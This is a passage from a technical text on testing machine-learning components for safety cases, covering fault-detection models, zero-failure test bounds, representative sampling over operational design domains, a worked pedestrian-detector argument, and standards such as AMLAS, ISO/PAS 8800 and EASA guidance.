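In Voas's model of fault detection, a test reveals a fault only if it executes the fault, the fault corrupts the program's data, and no later calculation cancels the error before it reaches the output. Voas and Miller's *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* describes PIE (propagation, infection and execution), a method that estimates the probability of each of these events for each line of a program. A tool runs the program on random inputs and counts how many reach the line. It then makes small changes to the line and counts how often they alter the data. Finally, it overwrites a variable with a random value and counts how often the output changes. In the paper's illustrations, a changed line alters the data in 345 of 1,000 executions, and an overwritten variable affects the output in 3 of 10 runs. If half of all inputs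 reached the line, a random test would have about a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3) of revealing a fault there.

In a neural network, almost every input runs all the code, so the outcome of a test depends on the other two events. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its score exceeds 0.5, and it has learned too little about dark clothing. In one frame, this weakness lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, and the test passes. In a slightly darker frame from the same cell, the score drops to 0.45 and the detector misses the pedestrian. Voas and Miller also found that tests are more likely to miss faults in functions with far more possible inputs than outputs. A detector is an extreme case of such a function because it turns millions of pixel values into a few boxes.

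For conventional software, the uniformity hypothesis justifies running one test per cell. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give the example of a braking system that should produce the same test result at any speed between 30 and 80 km/h. Wiesbrock's September 2026 report, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, relaxes the hypothesis for learned components. Testers should divide the cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, and they need more than one test per cell to measure that rate.

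### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector fails on a share p of the inputs in a cell. If a tester draws n inputs at random and independently, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough tests that a detector with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

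n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. For a small failure rate p, the number is close to 3 ÷ p. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method to papers from 1934 and 1983.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% or more |
| 30 | 9.5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

The carmaker's 30 encounters per cell could all pass even if the detector missed nearly one pedestrian in ten. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 4,603 tests instead of 2,995, whereas lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000.

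VerticalCAS has 76,416 cells after the reduction by physical constraints, so running 2,995 tests in each would take about 229 million tests. The 95% confidence would still apply only to each cell separately. If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 in every cell, about 3,800 cells would pass by chance. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that a safety argument relying on several such results must divide the permitted error among them. Dividing it among 76,416 cells raises the requirement to about 14,200 tests per cell, or nearly 1.1 billion in all. Simulating a small network that many times may be feasible, but even without the correction the carmaker would need 197,670 separate encounters for its 66 cells, far more than a test track can provide.

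All these numbers assume that no test fails. For a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a tester needs 45 tests if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. The tester should choose the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good has many chances to succeed by luck. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes confidence bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks the results, but they require more tests. If the team retrains the model after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

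*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 times has a 59% chance of producing no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and a model that does so half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean result hardly helps to tell the two apart.

### What the bound assumes

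The most important assumption is that tests are sampled at random within the cell. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so running one image 2,995 times provides no more evidence than running it once. Tests that bunch at one end of the 20–50 metre band are little better. The tester should draw inputs from the cell in the proportions in which they occur in real use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) assumes that inputs are spread evenly inside each cell, which is plausible for very small cells but less so for a 30-metre band. Tests deliberately placed at the edges of a cell are useful for finding failures, but they do not count towards the 2,995.

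The tests must also be independent of one another. Patel and Jung show how much this matters in a study of detectors that find cars in lidar data from two public collections, KITTI and nuScenes. The detectors reject detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which keeps the share of wrong detections below a limit. Patel and Jung checked whether a threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, still met the limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 were conclusive when they treated every frame as an independent test, but only five were when they treated each continuous recording as one test.

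The sound count is the number of recordings, because frames from one recording show the same cars on the same road in the same weather. For a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 recordings, and checking it takes another 368. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight. A team that planned its data collection by counting frames would not find out until too late that it had collected far too few recordings.

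The bound also depends on the test oracle. If the oracle wrongly passes half of all failures, 2,995 tests with no reported failures rule out only failure rates of 2 in 1,000 or more.

### The mix of conditions changes the score

Because every cell needs so many tests, teams will often settle for a claim about the ODD as a whole. That claim needs 2,995 clean tests in total, however many cells there are, provided that the team draws them in the proportions in which the conditions occur in use. A test set drawn this way is called representative.

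Wiesbrock illustrates the need for it with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each choose 1,000 photographs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, which gives the third row:

| Test set | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 900 | 100 | 94% |
| Second tester | 100 | 900 | 86% |
| Mix in Germany | 571 | 429 | 90.7% |

Both testers covered both animals, so coverage is 100% in each case. If the contract requires 90%, the first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it. Either could get the right answer by weighting the results:

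(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) = 90.7%

However, the weights must match the inputs the system will receive. A camera in a park would photograph more dogs than expected from the national figures, so the classifier would be less accurate there.

### A probability for every cell

For two animals, the proportions are easy to look up. For a whole ODD, Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which describes everything that can occur in the ODD and gives each cell a probability. A team builds and uses one in five steps:

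1. List the objects and conditions in the ODD, and divide their attributes into ranges to form cells.
2. Find out how often each value occurs on its own, for instance from weather records.
3. Describe how attributes depend on each other, either with rules ("no snow in warm weather") or with curves, such as the rise and fall of temperature during the day.
4. Let an algorithm compute a probability for every cell that preserves the frequencies from step 2 and follows the dependencies as closely as possible.
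5. Draw cells at random according to these probabilities, choose concrete values within each, and run the tests.

Suppose it is cold 40% of the time and snows 10% of the time. If the two were independent, snow would fall in warm weather 6% of the time. The rule against warm snow changes the probabilities as follows:

| | If independent | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, snow | 4% | 10% |
| Warm, snow | 6% | 0% |
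| Cold, no snow | 36% | 30% |
| Warm, no snow | 54% | 60% |

It is still cold 40% of the time and still snows 10% of the time. Experts therefore don't have to estimate every combination. If they later split "cold" into two ranges, the software recalculates the table.

With more values per attribute, many tables can fit the same frequencies and rules, and the one the algorithm chooses may not match reality. In his railway example, Wiesbrock gives the moving vehicles equal probabilities for every option and leaves out the dependencies between them. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can know the input distribution perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. A team should therefore repeat the calculation with other plausible proportions and report how much the result changes.

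### When to stop testing

Wiesbrock derives two rules for how many tests to draw from the model. In the first, p̂ is the share of tests that failed, d is the permitted error in that share, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

n ≥ (z ÷ d)² × p̂

The component passes if its observed failure rate, p̂, is less than p₀ − d, where p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and d is the permitted error. If p₀ is 0.001, p̂ is 0.0005 and d is 0.00025, the rule requires about 30,700 tests.

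This rule does not work when there are no failures. If ten tests all pass, p̂ is 0 and the formula gives n ≥ 0, so the team could stop testing at once. Wiesbrock intends the formula for large samples. A team that has seen few or no failures should use the zero-failure bound or its extension to small numbers of failures.

The second rule sets the number before testing. It assumes that the true failure rate p is about half the limit, and it controls the risks of rejecting a good component and accepting a bad one:

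n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

If both risks are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645, and a limit of 0.001 requires about 31,500 tests. This is about ten times the 2,995 tests that the zero-failure procedure requires, but the extra tests are worth running because the zero-failure procedure would reject most components that fail half as often as the limit allows. Such a component has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure.

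Representative sampling does not replace coverage. If a cell accounts for one in 100,000 encounters, there is a 73% chance that none of the 31,500 tests will fall in it.

### Adding up the cells

Coverage and representativeness come together in one formula. Let wᵢ be the exposure of cell i, meaning the share of encounters in use that fall in it, and let pᵢ be the failure rate there. For m cells,

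overall failure probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* uses this sum to estimate how often a classifier will fail in use. *The missing link* (2021) splits a safety case the same way, into one claim about the failure rate in each condition and another about how often the condition occurs, so a reviewer can challenge each separately. Every encounter must belong to exactly one cell. Patel and Jung note that distance can violate this requirement because a single frame may contain both near and far cars.

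The failure rate in an untested cell could be anything from 0 to 1. At worst, the detector always fails there, so untested cells add at most their total exposure to the overall failure probability.

In the carmaker's first round of tests, the six cells for snow at night had no samples. Suppose they account for 2% of encounters with pedestrians. If the detector missed every pedestrian in those cells and none elsewhere, it would still miss one in 50 overall. That is 20 times the limit if the requirement is at most one miss in 1,000 encounters. The coverage report would show only that 60 of 66 cells have data. If the same six cells made up one encounter in 100,000, they could account for at most a hundredth of the permitted misses.

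By the same arithmetic, a small number of tests in a rare condition can remove a large uncertainty. The team could allow the snow-at-night cells half of the permitted failure probability, or 0.0005. Since their exposure is 0.02, their failure rate must stay below 0.0005 ÷ 0.02, or 2.5%. If the team also splits the 5% error equally between the two groups of cells, it needs 146 encounters without a failure from snow at night and 7,229 from the other 60 cells, with each group sampled in realistic proportions.

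A mathematical proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion by testing alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but 1% of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, only that 1% can contribute failures, and 30 million failure-free runs within it are enough.

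*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* fills empty cells less cautiously. It treats the model's majority answer on random inputs from the cell as the correct label and counts how often the model gives a different answer. A detector that reported an empty road for every pedestrian in snow at night would get a perfect score in that cell. Without an independent label, the full exposure is the safer figure.

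### Equal weight, frequency or severity

Stefani and colleagues give every cell equal weight, which fits EASA's demand for completeness. They concede that this can direct effort towards conditions that hardly ever occur. Equal weights can also distort the failure rate. For a synthetic data set divided into 62,500 cells, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* reports a failure rate of 0.0030 when the cells are weighted equally and 0.0049 when they are weighted by exposure. Equal weighting understated the failure rate because the model failed more often in the common cells.

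Weighting by frequency has the opposite weakness, because the average can be acceptable even when the system misses one group too often. In an example from Wiesbrock himself, a railway system may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are the same size, the average is roughly at the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group separately.

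This again favors testing cells individually. If every cell meets the limit, the overall rate meets it for any mix of conditions, as Patel and Jung point out, provided the test inputs within each cell resemble those in use. The team then doesn't need to know the exposures, but it needs many more tests.

The dispute is partly about two decisions, which tests to run and how to count them. A team can test rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If snow at night makes up ten times its natural share of the tests, the team counts each of those results as one tenth. This correction works only if the team records how likely each input was to be chosen. *DeepSample* (2024) reviews such sampling methods for neural networks. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced one of them, DeepEST, which looks for inputs on which the network fails. In experiments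 with four networks, DeepEST generally found many more failures than other sampling methods while estimating accuracy well.

Neither equal weights nor frequencies reflect how much harm a failure would do. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) goes part of the way by multiplying the time a car spends in each speed range by the chance of a potentially dangerous situation there. One range in its motorway example accounts for 23% of driving but 36% of the dangerous situations. Wiesbrock defines risk as probability times severity, which suggests adding a severity sᵢ to each term of the sum:

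risk = w₁p₁s₁ + w₂p₂s₂ + … + wₘpₘsₘ

Suppose 10% of encounters happen in car parks at walking speed and 0.5% on dark rural roads at 80 km/h. If a missed pedestrian has a severity of 1 in the car park and 50 on the rural road, the weights (frequency times severity) are 0.10 and 0.25. Sampling by frequency alone would give the car park 20 times as many tests as the rural road, although the rural road carries more risk if the failure rates are equal.

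Severity scores depend on judgement, so the team should fix them in the coverage plan before testing. It can then use them to set stricter failure-rate limits for the cells where a miss would do the most harm, in addition to an overall limit. For example, if the limit is 1 in 100 for the car park and 1 in 1,000 for the rural road, the team needs at least 299 encounters without a miss in the car park and 2,995 on the rural road, however rarely the car drives there.

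## Choosing coverage evidence for a safety argument

The carmaker's team now has several figures for its pedestrian detector, including branch coverage of the supporting code, coverage of the ODD cells, a count of tested faults and an estimated failure rate. Each supports a different claim, but the team could easily cite one for the wrong claim because a high percentage looks reassuring next to almost any safety claim.

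### Which measure supports which claim

| Claim | Measure that can support it | What else the team needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests exercised the code around the model | Statement and branch coverage, with MC/DC where a standard requires it, leaving out the network's own code | Tests written from the requirements, all passed | A branch that never ran and that nobody can explain |
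| No listed region of the ODD is untested | Share of planned cells that met the planned standard, or t-way coverage if the grid is too large | Reasons for the list and for each exclusion, and results for each cell | An empty cell, or an important condition missing from the list |
| The test data are independent of the training data | None alone; combination difference and surprise show how new the test images are | Records of who collected the data, where and when, and a search for near-copies | Test frames from a drive that also supplied training frames |
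| The test data are relevant | Comparison with the conditions in the ODD and how often they occur | Images like those from the car's own camera, with correct labels | A different camera or country that changes what the detector sees |
| The system handles faults | Share of listed off-nominal conditions tested, by type and severity | A definition of a safe response, and proof that each fault reached the part under test | A listed fault without a test, or a monitor that passes by rejecting everything |
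| The failure rate is acceptable | None alone; ODD coverage shows how much of the car's use the tests left out | Enough independent tests in realistic proportions | Too few separate drives, wrong proportions, or a retrained model |

Neuron coverage does not appear in the table. It may help a team notice that its tests are repetitive, but the experiments so far do not support using a high value as a sign that few failures remain.

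*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. If a team claims that its pedestrian detector works in snow, missed pedestrians in snow would rebut the claim, while a lack of testing in snow would undercut it. Coverage evidence can answer only undercutting defeaters. A team whose detector misses pedestrians in snow needs to fix the detector or narrow the claim, even if coverage is 100%.

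### Burton's account of evidence

Burton explains the role of each kind of evidence with a causal model of failure. A limitation in the training data or the model's design leaves the trained model with a weakness. The weakness has no effect until an input exposes it and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing doesn't catch the error, the car may act unsafely.

Suppose the training images contain few people in dark clothes, so the detector learns to rely on bright clothing. At dusk, it misses a man in a black coat. If the radar also misses him, the car does not brake. Comparing test data with training data might have revealed the shortage of dark clothes, and ODD coverage might have shown that nobody had tested at dusk, but neither measures how often the car fails to brake.

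Burton groups the evidence for a safety argument into four categories:

- direct measurement of the failure rate
- evaluation of the model's weaknesses, for example by testing its robustness or covering the ODD systematically
- measures that catch errors during operation, such as a comparison with radar
- measures taken during design, such as improving the training data or restricting where the car may drive

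Burton considers no category of evidence sufficient alone. A team has to infer the failure rate in use from what it could measure, and he wants the combined evidence to make this "leap of faith" as small as possible.

In his analysis of a pedestrian detector, he uses coverage to address only one cause of missed pedestrians, poor generalisation. He proposes a balanced training set for this and measures it by its coverage of the ODD. The model can also miss pedestrians because small changes to an image cause errors, and here he proposes training on altered images and measuring robustness instead. Full coverage of the ODD would leave this second cause unexamined.

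The same analysis uses the term "diagnostic coverage" for the share of the model's errors that a safeguard catches during operation, not for how much the tests covered. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a comparison with radar catches 90% of those misses, the diagnostic coverage is 90% and the combined system misses 0.1% of pedestrians.

Burton notes that white-box coverage measures may not capture properties that lead to errors, and he uses them only to complement other analysis. More generally, he expects a team to show that any measure it uses correlates with the remaining safety-related failures. Neuron coverage does not meet this standard on present evidence. ODD coverage partly meets it, because an empty cell marks a condition in which a weakness could have gone unnoticed, but no known formula converts 90% coverage into a failure rate.

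*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines the gap between the estimated failure rate and the real one, using a four-level hierarchy of uncertainty adapted from Dow. The lowest level is chance, since another 1,000 pedestrians would give a slightly different number of misses. The second is how confident a team can be in its estimate, which improves with a larger sample. The third is whether the evidence is complete, and coverage helps most at this level. The highest is whether the team understands the problem well enough to know what evidence it needs.

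More tests of the same kind cannot resolve doubts at the top level. For example, Burton and Herd point out that nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so the team may not know about some characteristics that matter. Burton and Herd suggest changing the requirement so that the car detects every obstacle, human or not. The team could also restrict the environment in which the car operates and keep collecting evidence after release.

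Some researchers try to calculate confidence in the whole argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) in which test coverage is one variable, with others such as data appropriateness and model robustness. Burton and Herd warn that such calculations need reliable confidence values as inputs, and that the values are often subjective. A reviewer should ask how a team chose its value, such as 0.8 for "test coverage is adequate".

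Burton's later work keeps the same emphasis. In the keynote abstract *Safety under uncertainty*, Burton (2024) calls for understanding what popular machine-learning metrics contribute to a safety argument. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still find gaps in the assurance of AI-based systems compared with that of conventional safety-critical systems, and expect a combination of new methods to "go some way" towards closing them.

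### An argument for the pedestrian detector

The carmaker's argument needs a limit on the failure rate, which the team derives from a target for the whole vehicle, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* recommends. With invented test results, a short version might read:

1. While the car is inside its ODD and working normally, the detector misses fewer than 1% of the pedestrians who come within 80 metres. A miss means failing to report a pedestrian in five consecutive frames, or half a second. The limit assumes that the radar will notice most of the pedestrians the camera misses.
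2. The ODD has 60 cells and excludes snow at night. If snow starts to fall after dark, the car hands control to the driver.
3. The tests reached the planned 30 encounters in 56 cells. The other four cells, all for fog at dusk, have 11 to 25 encounters each.
4. In the 56 cells, the detector missed 9 of 1,680 pedestrians, with no more than two misses in any cell.
5. People outside the development team collected the test data on routes that supplied no training data, and a second group checked the labels.
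6. The tests ran every branch of the code that prepares the images and filters the detections. All of these tests passed.
7. The team drew another 1,000 encounters from the 56 cells in the proportions expected in use. The detector missed four, so its miss rate in these cells is below 0.92% with 95% confidence.
8. Fog at dusk makes up an estimated 0.05% of encounters. Even if the detector missed every pedestrian in those conditions, the overall miss rate would be below 0.97%.
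9. Some doubt remains. The proportions are estimates, and the ODD may omit a condition that matters. The claim does not extend to faults, attacks or departures from the ODD, and the team has tested only five of the ten conditions it listed under those headings.

The coverage result identifies the four cells with too little data. The estimate of how often those conditions occur puts an upper limit on how much failures in those cells could raise the overall failure rate. The 1,680 encounters cannot replace the 1,000 for estimating that rate, because the team ran the same number of tests in every cell regardless of how often its conditions occur.

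### Where a reviewer would attack it

Burton and Herd, following earlier work by Hawkins and colleagues, look for weak points in a safety argument's assumed context, its evidence, and the inference from its evidence to its claim.

The most serious weakness is in the context. The team excluded snow at night because they expected the car to recognise it and hand over control, but they have not yet tested whether it does. If the car fails to recognise the snow, it will keep driving with a detector that nobody has tested in those conditions. Narrowing the ODD raised coverage from 84.8% to 93.3%, but without a working handover it did not reduce the risk. As it stands, the argument might justify more tests with a trained safety driver but not a public release.

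A reviewer would also question the definition of a miss. A detector that reported a pedestrian in only one frame out of every five would never miss five in a row, so it would have a perfect score. The rest of the system might not respond to such intermittent detections. The team needs to show that five frames is the right number for the software that tracks pedestrians and decides when to brake.

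The allowance of 1% depends on the radar. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two detection algorithms that use separate cameras and each miss 15% of objects. If their failures are independent, both miss about 2% of objects (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). If the same conditions cause both to fail, they could both miss as many as 15%. A parked van can hide a child from the camera and the radar at once, so the carmaker needs joint test results for the two sensors.

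The estimate for fog at dusk leaves little margin. If these conditions make up 0.1% of encounters instead of 0.05%, the upper limit on the overall miss rate rises to about 1.01%, and the argument fails. The team could look for better weather records, but running the missing tests may be quicker.

The 1,000 further encounters may not be independent. If they came from only 40 drives, the 95% confidence would be badly overstated, so the report should give the number of separate drives.

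Two misses in a cell with 30 encounters are compatible with a true miss rate of almost 20% in that cell. But if the detector had the same miss rate in every cell, 9 misses in 1,680 pedestrians would still give a nearly 50% chance of at least one cell with two or more misses. The result alone therefore doesn't show that this cell is worse than the others. The team should test it again with new encounters, especially if it represents something dangerous, such as half-hidden pedestrians on rainy nights.

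Finally, the claim includes rare events inside the ODD, but the team has tested only two of the three on its list. The 1,000 ordinary encounters probably include no one lying in the road and no child running out between parked cars. The untested event needs its own test or an explicit exception in the claim. A reviewer could also ask about conditions on neither list, such as dark clothing, since the 56 full cells may contain hardly any pedestrians wearing it.

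### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Published guidance supports this kind of argument, but it leaves most of the numbers to the team. AMLAS, in the 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues, sets out six stages, from defining the scope of the argument to deploying the model. It requires the team to specify four properties of its data:

- relevance, which means that the data match the system and its environment
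- completeness, which means that the data include the conditions that might affect performance
- accuracy, for instance of the labels
- balance between classes, such as different types of road sign

Paterson and colleagues are not quite consistent about how these four properties apply to testing. In their argument pattern, they claim that the development, internal test and verification data are all relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Later they write that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete. The looser requirement makes sense for a test set that deliberately concentrates on difficult cases, but a reviewer could still use the pattern to demand completeness. A team that follows AMLAS should therefore state which requirements apply to each data set.

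AMLAS sets no minimum coverage. It calls for a justification that the verification data are sufficient, and recommends additional forms of verification because complete coverage is unlikely. Figures such as a mean average precision of 0.90 come from the road-sign example, so a team should not cite them as AMLAS requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example by Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which applies parts of it to the same kind of sign detector. Hawkins lists the requirements at the start of each phase, which makes it easy to separate them from his own choices:

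| What ISO/PAS 8800 requires | What Hawkins does in the example |
|---|---|
| Test cases that adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space | Adds images at the extremes of each range, and of difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign |
| Pass and fail criteria for every test case | Sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 |
| Test cases derived from a suitable mix of methods, including equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing | Asks experts what has troubled human drivers and earlier automated systems |
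| Data requirements that address shortcomings that could violate the safety requirements | Asks for every viable combination of six features, and adds synthetic images where heavy rain is scarce |
| A report to the vehicle's developers if the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space | Finds that the model stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

None of the requirements that Hawkins lists gives a coverage percentage, so the team has to argue for its own interpretation of "adequately". The requirement to report limits is useful for coverage evidence because it obliges the detector's developers to tell the vehicle team about problems such as snow at night. To use the haze result, the team must also show what density of real fog a haze level of 0.5 represents, because that level is a setting in an image-processing model.

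ISO/PAS 8800 also requires evidence that supports confidence that there are no unintended functions. Code coverage cannot reveal such functions in a network, so the team has to use other methods, such as searching for inputs that cause unexpected detections.

The example shows why a team should check whether it can meet data requirements before copying them. The six features have 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins describes completeness as covering the features for all classes of sign. With 43 classes, that makes 74,304 combinations if all are viable, but the whole collection has only about 52,000 images, too few for even one image of each combination. The team would have to exclude combinations that cannot occur, generate synthetic images or settle for a weaker target, such as all pairs of features.

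### UL 4600 and aviation guidance

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a wider trend towards standards that set high-level objectives and expect a structured safety case, but let developers choose how to show that they have met the objectives. Under a standard of this type, the developer has to justify the coverage measure as well as the result. The carmaker would have to explain why these 60 cells and 30 encounters per cell are suitable, as well as report that it achieved 93.3%.

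In Europe, EASA (2024) published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. The paper gives guidance on machine learning that assists people (Level 1) and on systems that work in a team with them (Level 2), including some that make decisions automatically under human oversight.

The demands in EASA's approach most relevant to coverage are representativeness and completeness. Completeness concerns whether the data reach all parts of the ODD. Stefani and colleagues check the two separately and require 100% coverage. That requirement is part of their method, so an applicant who adopts it should not present it as an EASA threshold.

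A formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. In a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the framework initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. The ban on continuous learning helps keep coverage evidence valid, since a model that changed in service would no longer be the one the team tested. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Anyone citing NPA 2025-07 in a safety argument should identify it as a proposal,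 not a binding rule.

EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave the previous target of June 2026. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

That presentation describes a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting thresholds and on how much error is acceptable. It does not mention structural coverage of the model. The first issue would apply only up to level C, and only to models that learn from labelled data before deployment and stop learning afterwards.

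EUROCAE's target for the companion document on use cases is 30 June 2027, six months after its target for the standard. Early applicants may therefore have to decide what counts as sufficient coverage without official worked examples. Before testing begins, they would do well to agree with the certification authority on the cells, the number of tests and how to treat gaps.
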